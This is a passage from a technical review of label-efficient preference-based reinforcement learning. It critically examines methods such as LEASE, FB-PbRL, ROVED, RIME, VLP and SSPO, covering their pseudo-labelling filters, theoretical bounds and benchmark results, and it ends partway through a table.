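On Cheetah-run, Bai and colleagues also found that agents overestimated their future rewards by 32% with SURF, 25% with MRN and 7% with STAR. These percentages are approximate because the agents' estimates use learned rewards, while the comparison uses the true reward. Preference labels don't determine where zero lies on the learned reward's scale, and Bai and colleagues don't explain how they made the two rewards comparable. Still, SURF changes only how the reward model learns, so it doesn't directly reduce this error.

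Other recent work saves labels by changing which behaviour the teacher sees. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing queries to improve the reward model overall may not improve the agent. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which selects queries that the current policy would be likely to produce, because old experience may no longer resemble what the agent does. This selection alone can make the reward model overfit to early answers, so PoLiCER also periodically resets the reward model and the value estimates. Heo and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms existing methods on locomotion and arm tasks. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) pick pairs with visible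 motion in different directions, which are easier for a person to judge, and steer exploration towards preferred states that the agent has rarely visited. SENIOR beat five other methods on six simulated arm tasks and four real ones.

The concern about old experience also applies to SURF's machine labels. SURF picks the teacher's queries by disagreement but draws its unlabelled pairs uniformly at random from the agent's stored history. As training goes on, a growing share of that history shows behaviour the agent no longer produces. The reward model has had the most time to become confident about these older pairs, so they pass the threshold easily. Recently discovered behaviour is rare in the pool and gets no machine label if the model is unsure about it.

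## Labelling simulated trajectories from a fixed dataset (LEASE, 2024)

SURF draws its unlabelled pairs from experience that the agent keeps collecting. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recordings, made earlier by a person or another policy, and never acts in the environment during training. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is aimed at uses such as exoskeletons, where comfort is hard to write down as a reward and long training sessions tire the wearer. The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards, and a small set of preference labels defines the task.

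A policy trained this way may favour actions that never appear in the recordings, and no new experience will correct a wrong guess about them. Offline algorithms are therefore designed to guard against such errors. LEASE uses two of them unchanged: conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values from recorded actions only.

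### Making new clips without acting

LEASE adds a learned model of the environment, which lets the system simulate behaviour that nobody recorded.

1. Seven networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The system keeps the best five.
2. Three reward models learn from 100 labelled pairs.
3. The policy trains on the recordings, using the learned reward. At intervals, the system runs the current policy inside the environment model and stores the simulated trajectories.
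4. Also at intervals, the reward models label pairs of simulated trajectories. A filter drops the doubtful pairs, and the reward models train on the rest together with the original 100.

Because the current policy produces the clips, the pseudo-labels cover the agent's current tendencies, whereas SURF's pool fills up with old behaviour. But the environment model can be wrong, and the filter checks only the label, so a physically impossible movement passes if its label is confident. Liu and colleagues leave the quality of the simulated clips to future work.

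### Confidence and agreement

Let $\bar P$ be the average probability that the three reward models give to the segment they favour, and $s$ the standard deviation of the three probabilities. LEASE keeps a pair if

$$\bar P > \kappa_p \quad \text{and} \quad s < \kappa_\tau$$

Here $\kappa_p$ is a confidence threshold like SURF's, set to 0.85 for walking robots and 0.95 for a robot hand. The uncertainty limit $\kappa_\tau$ is 0.05 with CQL and 0.08 with IQL.

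Two invented pairs show why an average is not enough:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Kept at 0.85 and 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Y | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.184 | No |

Both pairs pass the confidence test with the same average, but for Y, two models' predictions are almost certain while the third's is close to 50/50. All three models learned from the same 100 labels, so those labels evidently don't determine the preference for Y.

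The uncertainty test can't detect an error that all three models share. It also has little or no effect when the confidence threshold is high. Since no probability can exceed 1, the standard deviation of three probabilities with average $\bar P$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - \bar P)$. For an average above 0.95 that is less than 0.071, so a limit of 0.08 rejects nothing. Liu and colleagues used this threshold and limit for IQL on the hand tasks. With a limit of 0.05, the test can reject only pairs whose average lies between 0.95 and about 0.965.

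### The bound on the reward model's error

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathcal{L} \le \hat{\mathcal{L}} + \eta\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l + N_u)}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the reward model's expected loss on new pairs, and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is its loss on the training pairs, including those with machine labels.
- $\eta$ is an upper limit on the share of machine labels that are wrong, and $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. Their product grows with wrong machine labels.
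- $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the chosen family of reward models could fit pure noise. It is larger for more flexible models and usually shrinks with more data.
- The last term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, whether people ($N_l$) or the reward models ($N_u$) labelled them.

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 human labels alone, the last term is 0.41. Adding 9,900 machine labels cuts it to 0.04, a reduction of 0.37. But if 12% of those labels are wrong and $\Omega$ is 3, the error term adds 0.36, which cancels nearly all of the reduction.

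Liu and colleagues argue that the filter keeps both $\eta$ and $\Omega$ small. The filter plausibly reduces the number of wrong labels, but $\Omega$ also has to cover the loss on the true label when the machine label is wrong. That loss is $-\ln(1 - \bar P)$, which is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99, so a stricter filter increases the loss from each remaining error.

The theorem takes $\eta$ as given, so it can't show whether the machine labels are accurate enough to help. It assumes that all pairs are drawn independently from the distribution on which the reward model will be evaluated, but filtered clips from a simulator violate this assumption. It also combines random and systematic errors into a single rate.

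### What the policy guarantee assumes

A second theorem limits how much worse the trained policy $\hat\pi$ can be than $\mu$, the policy that made the recordings. In simplified form,

$$J(\mu) - J(\hat\pi) \le \xi + \frac{1 + C}{1 - \gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is a policy's true discounted reward, $\xi$ is the shortfall due to the offline algorithm itself and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The reward model's average error on the recorded behaviour is at most $\varepsilon$, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of preference pairs. $C$ is the ratio of the average error on the new policy's behaviour to the average error on the recordings. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, an average error of 0.01 per step allows a loss of 2 in total reward.

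The guarantee assumes that some reward function in the chosen family comes close to the true one, that rewards are bounded, and that the labelled segments come from the recordings. The guarantee is useful only if $C$ is modest, which is most likely when the new policy stays close to the recorded behaviour. The proof also covers a reward model trained on the preference dataset alone. Liu and colleagues argue informally that good machine labels would tighten the bound.

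There is also a problem with $\varepsilon$, because preference labels don't determine the zero point of the reward. A reward model whose scores are all 0.5 too high can fit the labels perfectly, and more labels won't remove the offset. The proof therefore needs a further assumption that fixes the zero point. The offset cancels when two policies are compared, so a proof based on differences in reward might still establish the result.

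### A hundred labels against two thousand

Liu and colleagues used 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. Six contain recordings of simulated walking robots, and six of a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or swings a hammer. An earlier project, Uni-RLHF, had collected 2,000 labels for each dataset, from crowd workers for the robots and from a script for the hand. LEASE used the first 100 labels of each set. Its scores are averages over three runs, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one.

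| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels plus machine labels (LEASE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Robots, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

The middle column is the control without machine labels, and LEASE scores higher in every row. The largest gain, 5 points for robots with CQL, depends heavily on one dataset. On Walker medium-expert, which mixes recordings of a mediocre and an expert policy, the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6, with a standard deviation of 18 between runs. The average gain on the other five datasets was 1.9 points.

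The 2,000-label scores come from Uni-RLHF's code. When Liu and colleagues ran that code with 100 labels and CQL, it scored 62.8 on the robots and 59.2 on the hand. The other 1,900 labels therefore added only 1.7 points on the robots, so there was little for machine labels to replace. LEASE's 1.6-point lead over this 100-label version again comes entirely from Walker medium-expert, and LEASE scored slightly lower on average on the other five robot datasets.

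More labels seem to have mattered most for the robot tasks with IQL. On Hopper medium-expert, the score was 94.3 with 2,000 labels and 56.0 with 100. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, it was 91.0 with 2,000 labels and 59.1 with 100. LEASE scored 55.9 on Hopper and 60.2 on HalfCheetah, so its machine labels closed almost none of the gap. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour in these recordings, which also limits the variety of the simulated clips. Differences in code may explain part of the gap, since they report no run of Uni-RLHF's code with 100 labels and IQL.

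### Did the filter help?

Liu and colleagues report that policies trained with the filter scored 5.6% higher on average than policies trained on all the machine labels. Setting the control with no machine labels beside these results makes the filter look less impressive. These are four of the robot datasets with IQL:

| Dataset | No machine labels | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker medium | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
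| Hopper medium | 56.7 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 59.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

Unfiltered labels lowered the score on three of the four, and the filter mostly undid the damage.

The thresholds also need careful tuning. On Walker medium with CQL, four combinations of the two thresholds scored 78.4, 72.4, 70.6 and 70.3, while training without machine labels scored 77.4. On the expert pen recordings, the four scores ranged from 122.9 to 130.6, compared with 128.1 without machine labels. In both cases, only the combination that Liu and colleagues adopted beat training without machine labels. Real users couldn't make that comparison because they don't have the true reward.

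The filter's direct effect on label accuracy was small. On the three expert hand datasets, accuracy averaged 87.4% with both tests, 86.0% with the confidence test alone, 85.1% with the uncertainty test alone and 85.4% with no filter. The paper's text reports improvements of 4.5%, 2.8% and 6.9% for pen, door and hammer, but its table shows gains of 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

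With CQL and only 20 human labels, LEASE scored 63.6 on the robot tasks, less than a point below its score with 100 labels. Liu and colleagues say this is because D4RL's rewards are simple enough to learn from very few labels.

The scores may also depend very little on the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers or negated true rewards. Offline algorithms, including CQL and IQL, often learned good policies anyway. These algorithms keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, and recordings of failures often stop early, so an agent that stays within the data for as long as possible copies the successes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* likewise found that a trivial reward was enough in many offline tasks, which makes those tasks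 poor tests of learned rewards.

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. LEASE was published after this advice but has no such control, so readers can't tell from its scores how much the agents' performance depended on preference labels of any kind.

### Learning the environment before the preferences

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) avoided D4RL in the main experiments of *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* because of this survival instinct. Their method, FB-PbRL, also learns how the environment behaves from unlabelled recordings, but it creates no clips or machine labels.

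During pre-training, one network turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$. Another network, $F$, takes a state, an action and a vector $z$ that represents a task. Training adjusts both networks until $F(s, a, z) \cdot \phi(s')$ matches the time the agent will spend in state $s'$, with later visits discounted, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy for task $z$. The value of the action for that task is then $F(s, a, z) \cdot z$, so the system has a policy for every $z$ before anyone has expressed a preference.

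The labels only have to pick out the right $z$. With $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ for the averages of $\phi$ over two segments, the model predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{z \cdot \phi_A}}{e^{z \cdot \phi_A} + e^{z \cdot \phi_B}}$$

If the networks stay fixed, finding $z$ is a convex problem with a few hundred unknowns, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The full method then fine-tunes the networks together with $z$.

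The formula is Bradley-Terry with a reward proportional to $\phi(s) \cdot z$, so $z$ is in effect a very small reward model built on pre-trained features. Yang and colleagues describe the method as learning without a reward model, but it removes only the separate reward network.

LEASE was tested on 16 simulated tasks, with 2,000 scripted labels for each task and five runs. The scores are averages over the four tasks in each domain.

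| Domain | Best earlier offline method | Same pre-training, separate reward model | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |
| PointMass | 338 | Not reported | 571 |

The version with a separate reward model achieves about 70% of the improvement over earlier methods in Cheetah and Walker, and just under 40% in Quadruped. Pre-training therefore seems to matter more than removing the reward model in Cheetah and Walker.

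FB-PbRL also performed well with fewer labels. Cutting them from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on Quadruped by about 10%. On Walker with fewer than 500 labels, it fell slightly behind a method that receives the true reward for 10,000 steps.

The results with human labels are harder to interpret. With 100 labelled pairs for each of two pen datasets, FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89, while the earlier method DPPO scored 76 and 75. The human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs, more often than random labels would. Yang and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limited their method's performance. But the pen recordings come from D4RL, so the survival instinct may also have produced good scores despite the labels.

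These experiments show that unlabelled recordings can be very useful without machine labels. But Yang and colleagues didn't compare FB-PbRL with LEASE or SURF, or test it with machine labels added, so the results don't show that machine labels are unnecessary. Pre-training also took about 20 hours per domain, though all tasks in a domain can share it, and fine-tuning took another 10 hours.

FB-PbRL still depends on what the recordings contain. In PointMass, an agent has to reach one of four rooms in a maze, and the recordings rarely include visits to the bottom-right one. The full method averaged 6 points there and between 598 and 927 in the others. LEASE's environment model also learns only from recordings, so simulating more clips wouldn't reliably fill such a gap.

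## A vision-language model that defers when unsure (ROVED, 2026)

FB-PbRL's pre-training covers how an environment behaves, but not what people want done in it. ROVED (Ghosh et al., 2026) starts from a model pretrained on images and text, which can turn a written task such as "open the door" into rough preference labels before anyone has compared a pair. ROVED sends some of the pairs with uncertain labels to a trusted labeller and uses the answers to improve both the pretrained model and the reward model. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer queries.

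### A label from a sentence and two clips

In ROVED's vision-language embedding model, one network turns the task description $l$ into a list of numbers, $F_L(l)$, and another turns a camera image $o_t$ into a list $F_I(o_t)$. Pre-training on captioned images makes the two lists similar when the picture matches the text. The score of a frame is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(l),\, F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\|F_L(l)\|\,\|F_I(o_t)\|}$$

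ROVED adds up the scores over the 50 frames of each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as better. If A's frames average 0.24 and B's average 0.22, the totals are 12 and 11, and the label is a firm "A is better", just as it would be if A's total were only 0.01 higher than B's.

By default, ROVED uses LIV, an embedding model pretrained on kitchen videos. LIV labels a pair in under a hundredth of a second. Its scores tend to be higher when a task is nearly complete, but they are noisy, and agents trained directly on them achieved no meaningful success.

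### Accept, flip or ask

1. The agent explores for 6,000 steps. The trusted labeller then compares 250 pairs, which train both the reward model and the embedding model.
2. Every 3,000 steps, the system draws 128 pairs from stored experience, and the embedding model labels them.
3. The system computes the probability that the reward model gives to each label. It accepts labels with a high probability and flips those with a probability near zero. The remaining pairs form a middle group.
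4. The trusted labeller compares up to 32 pairs from the middle group, as long as the budget lasts.
5. The reward model trains on the accepted, flipped and trusted labels. The embedding model trains only on the trusted ones.

Step 3 measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a firm label, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gives that label.

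| Probability given to the label | Divergence | Result with a lower threshold of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | Accept |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | Middle group |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Flip |

The upper threshold is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.001. The lower one changes during training. Ghosh and colleagues took both from *RIME*, which has a theorem to justify the lower one. Suppose the reward model's loss on every correctly labelled pair is at most $\rho$. It then gives each right label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. The divergence of a wrong label is therefore at least

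$$-\ln\big(1 - e^{-\rho}\big) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, right labels have a divergence of at most 0.1 and wrong ones at least 2.35, so they are easy to tell apart. At $\rho = \ln 2$ (about 0.69), the two limits are equal, and the theorem no longer separates right labels from wrong ones.

In practice nobody knows which labels are right, so RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it kept at the last update, which makes each threshold depend on the one before. It also adds an allowance for unfamiliar behaviour, which starts at three standard deviations of the divergences and falls to one. If the largest accepted loss is about equal to the threshold, the formula without the allowance settles near ln 2, where the reward model gives the label a 50% chance. *RIME* reports thresholds that settled not far from this, at 0.71 on Button Press and 0.97 on Walker,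 which correspond to probabilities of 49% and 38%.

Ghosh and colleagues don't report where the threshold settles in ROVED, but they use RIME's settings. If it settles at a similar value, ROVED would accept a label even when the reward model puts the pair at 50/50. It would also ignore how unsure the embedding model was, because a firm label doesn't record how close the two totals were. Pairs would then reach the trusted labeller when the two models disagree, not simply because one of them is unsure.

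### Random errors and repeated ones

*RIME* tested the filter on labels from a scripted teacher that flips a fixed share of its answers at random. The scores are success rates in percent for the two arm tasks and returns for Walker.

| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 |
| | RIME | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 |
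| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 36.6 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| | RIME | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |

The biggest difference was on Button Press with 20% errors, where RIME mostly succeeded and PEBBLE mostly failed. With 30% errors on the same task, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's success rate to 80.0% but PEBBLE's to only 22.0%. RIME failed on Cheetah with 40% errors and on Walker with 45%, even with ten times the usual number of labels.

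Some of RIME's gain comes from pretraining the reward model, before any labels arrive, to predict the bonus that the agent gets for exploring. On Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% errors, the full method scored 741, the filter without pretraining 457, and PEBBLE 431. ROVED apparently has no such pretraining, though its 250 initial labels may serve the same purpose.

A more serious difference is that an embedding model tends to make the same mistake on every similar pair. The reward model can learn that mistake, and the wrong labels then agree with its predictions and pass the filter. When errors are random, correct labels on similar pairs outweigh the wrong ones, so the wrong labels disagree with the reward model's predictions and the filter can catch them.

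Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of this problem in *Preference VLM*. Their system, PrefVLM, is ROVED's direct predecessor and uses the same filter. When they applied the filter to the embedding model's labels without any human labels, success did not improve significantly. They concluded that filtering had amplified the errors, because the reward model doing the filtering had learned from the same faulty labels.

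### How accurate are the machine labels?

Neither of these papers reports how many machine labels were correct. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, measured this for LIV and for their own preference estimator, also called VLP. The VLP estimator uses an instruction to give each whole video one score, and prefers the video with the higher score.

VLP learned from 45 Meta-world tasks. For each task, scripted policies produced 32 expert recordings, 32 that stopped about halfway and 32 of random movement. The training labels follow from three rules:

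- If both videos and the instruction belong to the same task, the better performance wins.
- If both videos show a different task from the one in the instruction, they tie.
- If only one video shows the task in the instruction, that video wins, even if its movements are random and the other video shows an expert.

Nobody had to compare pairs, but the method needs a working policy for every training task. Liu and colleagues then tested VLP on five other tasks, using scripted labels as the standard.

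| Task | LIV | VLP |
|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 62% | 93% |
| Door Close | 97% | 100% |
| Drawer Close | 39% | 96% |
| Faucet Close | 97% | 100% |
| Window Open | 16% | 98% |
| Average | 62.2% | 97.4% |

The test was easier than VLP's average suggests. Liu and colleagues sorted each task's recordings into two clusters and built 100 pairs from segments of both. They also report that VLP's labels had a correlation of only 0.57 with the scripted ones on Window Open. If each cluster had won half the pairs, 98% accuracy would give a correlation of about 0.96. A correlation of 0.57 fits one cluster winning 97 or 99 of the 100 pairs. By the same calculation, one cluster won at least 95 pairs on Drawer Close and at least 89 on Button Press. Always choosing the better cluster would therefore have scored about as well as VLP on these tasks, and a person could probably have identified that cluster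 by comparing a single pair.

LIV's results of 16% and 97% then mostly reflect whether it ranked the two clusters correctly. On Window Open it evidently ranked them the wrong way round, a repeated error of the kind the filter can miss. LIV may do better or worse in ROVED, where the task descriptions are worded differently and the clips come from an agent in training.

Liu and colleagues also trained offline policies on 100 labels per task. With one of three algorithms, the average success rate was 71.0% with VLP's labels and 62.9% with scripted labels. They suggest that the benchmark's rewards may not capture the goal on some tasks. But on Window Open, only two of the 100 labels differed, and success rose from 62.4% with scripted labels to 69.7% with VLP's. The standard deviation was more than 6 points in both cases, so chance seems a more likely explanation for that gain.

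Accuracy can be much lower when the two options are close. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took 100 images from expert runs of each task and had Ovis2, a vision-language model that answers in words, compare every pair in both orders. On four Meta-world tasks its accuracy was between 48% and 59%, while always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. Ovis2 chose the second image in more than 80% of comparisons. ROVED's embedding model can't have this position bias because it scores each segment separately.

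Müller and Kudenko limit the harm from such poor labels. They learn a score $\Phi$ for each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a true reward for success. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of an episode, this addition provably leaves the best policies unchanged, so wrong labels can slow learning but can't change its goal. However, the method needs a program that detects success, which many users of preference-based learning don't have.

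### Adapting the embedding model

ROVED instead is designed to improve the labels. It leaves the pretrained text and image networks unchanged and adds a small trainable network on top of each. The new score is the cosine similarity between the outputs of the two added networks. Training fits these scores to the trusted labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The added layers also learn to predict the action that led from one frame to the next. On Meta-world, an action is four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for opening or closing it. The agent records its own actions, so this training can use stored experience and needs no labels. This training makes the image representation sensitive to small movements of the robot.

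In the ablations, the agent's success rate rose at first and later dropped when there was no adaptation, and also when the layers were trained on preferences but not on actions. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the trusted labels come from an early, poor policy. They also plot the scores along five expert runs of two tasks, and the scores follow the progress of the task more closely after adaptation. However, the plots don't cover the agent's own attempts, which the embedding model has to judge.

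The embedding model may go without correction for most of the training. At 32 pairs per session, a limit of 2,500 trusted labels can be reached after about 211,000 steps, while the reward model takes about 700,000 steps to receive all 30,000 of its labels at 128 per session. In PrefVLM's pseudocode, all adaptation, including the training on actions, stops once the human labels are used up. If ROVED does the same, the embedding model has to cope with the later distribution shift using what it learned in the first third of the run.

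### Results on Meta-world

ROVED is very similar in design to PrefVLM but was tested more broadly. PrefVLM was tested on five tasks with 1,000 trusted labels each, and it matched the performance of PEBBLE, which had 2,000. Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight tasks and set each task's budget based on how many queries PEBBLE needed for a success rate above 50%. ROVED needed about half as many queries as PEBBLE on most tasks. It needed 63.5% fewer on Button Press, 66.6% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. With equal budgets, ROVED also did better than SURF and MRN on every task.

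A version of ROVED that sent random pairs to the trusted labeller and left out the filter did worse than the full system, but it could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of trusted labels. Since the pairs were random, this suggests that the embedding model's labels helped even without filtering. No experiment used ROVED's method of choosing pairs without the embedding model's labels, so the contribution of that method alone is unknown.

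The choice of embedding model made little difference. Replacing LIV with a newer one, DecisionNCE, improved the results on Sweep Into slightly.

The adapted layers can also be reused on a related task. Ghosh and colleagues started training on Drawer Open with the layers trained on Door Open, and on Window Open with those trained on Window Close. In the best result, ROVED used 2,500 queries to match PEBBLE's performance with 25,000, which is 90% fewer. In the worst, it used 75% fewer.

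ROVED achieves much of that saving without transfer. If the 90% refers to Drawer Open, as seems likely, ROVED needed about 5,000 queries there without transfer, and the layers from Door Open halved that number. Transfer also halved the number of labels in PrefVLM, from 1,000 to 500. Ghosh and colleagues call the savings cumulative, but the percentages leave out the labels for the first task. In PrefVLM, Window Close and Window Open together took 1,500 labels, compared with 4,000 for PEBBLE, a saving of 62.5% over the two tasks rather than 75%.

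Transfer between doors and drawers, or between opening and closing the same window, is also a favourable case. Transfer between unrelated tasks could do harm if training has biased the layers towards movements that are wrong for the new task, and neither paper tests this.

### Who was the trusted labeller?

Ghosh and colleagues write that the trusted labeller can be a person or a large vision-language model, but they don't say which they used in their main experiments. It was almost certainly a program, because five runs of PEBBLE with 25,000 queries each require 125,000 judgements. A person making 750 an hour would need 167 hours to label the data for that one line on one graph. The paper on PrefVLM refers to human feedback throughout but doesn't describe any labellers, and its main comparisons would have taken about as long to label.

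This matters more for ROVED than for PEBBLE, because the trusted labeller gets the pairs on which two models disagree. Some of these will be near-ties, which a script decides without error and a person may not. In RIME, the filter screens the teacher's labels. In PrefVLM's pseudocode, the trusted labels skip the filter and train both models, so a person's mistakes would reach the reward model directly and would also spread to later machine labels. The error rate can be high. When five students with no background in robotics judged backflips for *RIME*, nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. (RIME still learned to do backflips from 100 such labels.)

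In a separate experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large model from 2024, as the trusted labeller, on only a few tasks because of the cost. They tested ROVED against RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that gets all its labels from such a model and compares single images instead of clips. ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. At about 5 seconds per query, that saves 14 hours. The embedding model is roughly 550 times faster, less than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper. No person labels anything in this version, so it reduces computing, not human work.

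### The risk in flipping labels

When the reward model gives a label a probability below 0.001, ROVED flips it to the label the reward model predicts. A flipped label is therefore a pseudo-label with a confidence threshold of 0.999, like some of SURF's, except that another model had produced the opposite label.

If the embedding model was right, flipping its label removes the one label that could have corrected the reward model's error. That label would have had a slope of almost 1 in the reward model's loss, the strongest correction a single label can give. The flipped label has a slope of less than 0.001, so it adds very little wrong training. Flipping also keeps the pair away from the trusted labeller. A label with a probability of 0.002 can go to a person, but one with a probability of 0.0005 can't, even though a mistake there would be more serious.

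How often flipping is right depends on both models. Suppose that the reward model is right in 95% of the cases in which it is this confident, and that the two models make their errors independently. (Both assumptions are only for illustration.)

| Accuracy of the embedding model | Share of flips that are right |
|---|---|
| 62% | 92% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 97% | 37% |

When the embedding model is poor, flipping its label is likely to correct it. As adaptation improves the embedding model, a disagreement becomes more likely to mean that the reward model is wrong, but the upper threshold stays the same. If the embedding model were as accurate as VLP was on its test pairs, most flips would be harmful.

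The evidence for flipping comes from *RIME*. With 30% random errors, removing flipping lowered the success rate on Button Press from 80.0% to 51.4% and the return on Walker from 741 to 693, although the runs varied widely. This test favoured flipping because the errors were independent of the reward model. Ghosh and colleagues did not test ROVED without flipping, or report how many labels it flipped and how many of those flips were right. One safeguard would be to send a few of the flipped pairs to the trusted labeller in each session and stop flipping if the labeller often agreed with the embedding model.

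## Few labelled pairs and many unlabelled answers in language-model training (SSPO, 2025)

In language-model training, people compare whole answers to a prompt instead of short clips, which takes much longer. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of 5 to 10 minutes and $10 to $30 for an expert comparison. But unlabelled answers are plentiful, because large datasets already exist for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. These datasets usually have one answer per prompt, so there is no pair to compare. The paper's method, semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), uses a few hundred labelled pairs to sort these single answers into good and bad.

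### A policy that scores its own answers

The robot systems fit a reward model and then train a policy on its scores. Preference optimisation needs no separate reward model, because it computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the score depends on how much more probable an answer is under the model in training than under a fixed reference model. SSPO takes its score from a later method, SimPO, which does without the reference model:

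$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words). The score is thus the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, which is 10 in SSPO. For a labelled pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \Delta\big)$$

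where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin $\Delta$ of 2. Suppose the log-probability averages −0.5 per token for the winner and −0.8 for the loser. The scores are −5 and −8, the winner's lead is 3, and the loss is 0.31. Training widens the lead by making the winner more probable relative to the loser, so a single update changes both the reward and the policy.

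### An imaginary opponent

For a single answer, Lee and colleagues imagine an opponent whose score lies exactly at a threshold $\delta$. An answer above the threshold gets the pseudo-label "good" and one below it gets "bad". The loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -p \log \sigma(r - \delta) & \text{if } r > \delta \\ -(1-p) \log \sigma(\delta - r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the assumed share of good answers, normally 0.5. Training makes the "good" answers more probable and the "bad" ones less so.

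The labelled pairs determine the threshold. At each step, the system estimates how the scores of winners and losers are distributed in the current batch and finds the value that minimises the expected share of errors:

$$R(\delta) = p \cdot P(r_w < \delta) + (1 - p) \cdot P(r_l > \delta)$$

It then averages this value with the earlier thresholds, giving the earlier thresholds 95% of the weight. This smoothing is probably essential. The smallest general-purpose experiment had 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single answers, so a batch of 64 that mixed them in proportion would contain fewer than two labelled pairs.

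The labelled pairs also dominate the loss at first. Their weight starts at 1 and decays towards their share of the data, which is 2.9% in that experiment.

Unlike SURF, SSPO has no confidence threshold. Every single answer gets a label, and the loss has its steepest slope for the answers whose labels are most doubtful. With $p = 0.5$, an answer 0.1 above the threshold has a slope of −0.24, while one 5 points above has a slope of −0.003. (Lee and colleagues write that an answer far above the threshold gets a strong signal, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

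### When does a good threshold exist?

Lee and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It assumes that the scores of the $n$ losers are independent draws from one distribution and those of the $n$ winners from another. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve. Let $\mu_l < \mu_w$ be the two means, and let $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_w$ measure the spreads. Choose distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ such that

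$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2 / 2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2 / 2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \alpha$$

If $\mu_l + t_1$ is at most $\mu_w - t_2$, then any threshold between these two values lies above every loser and below every winner with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

With 611 pairs, equal spreads and $\alpha = 0.05$, the condition requires the means to be nearly nine standard deviations apart. Two invented examples show the difference this makes. In both, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and bad answers have an average score of 0.

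| Average score of good answers | Best threshold | Share of labels that are wrong | Guaranteed chance of separating all 611 pairs |
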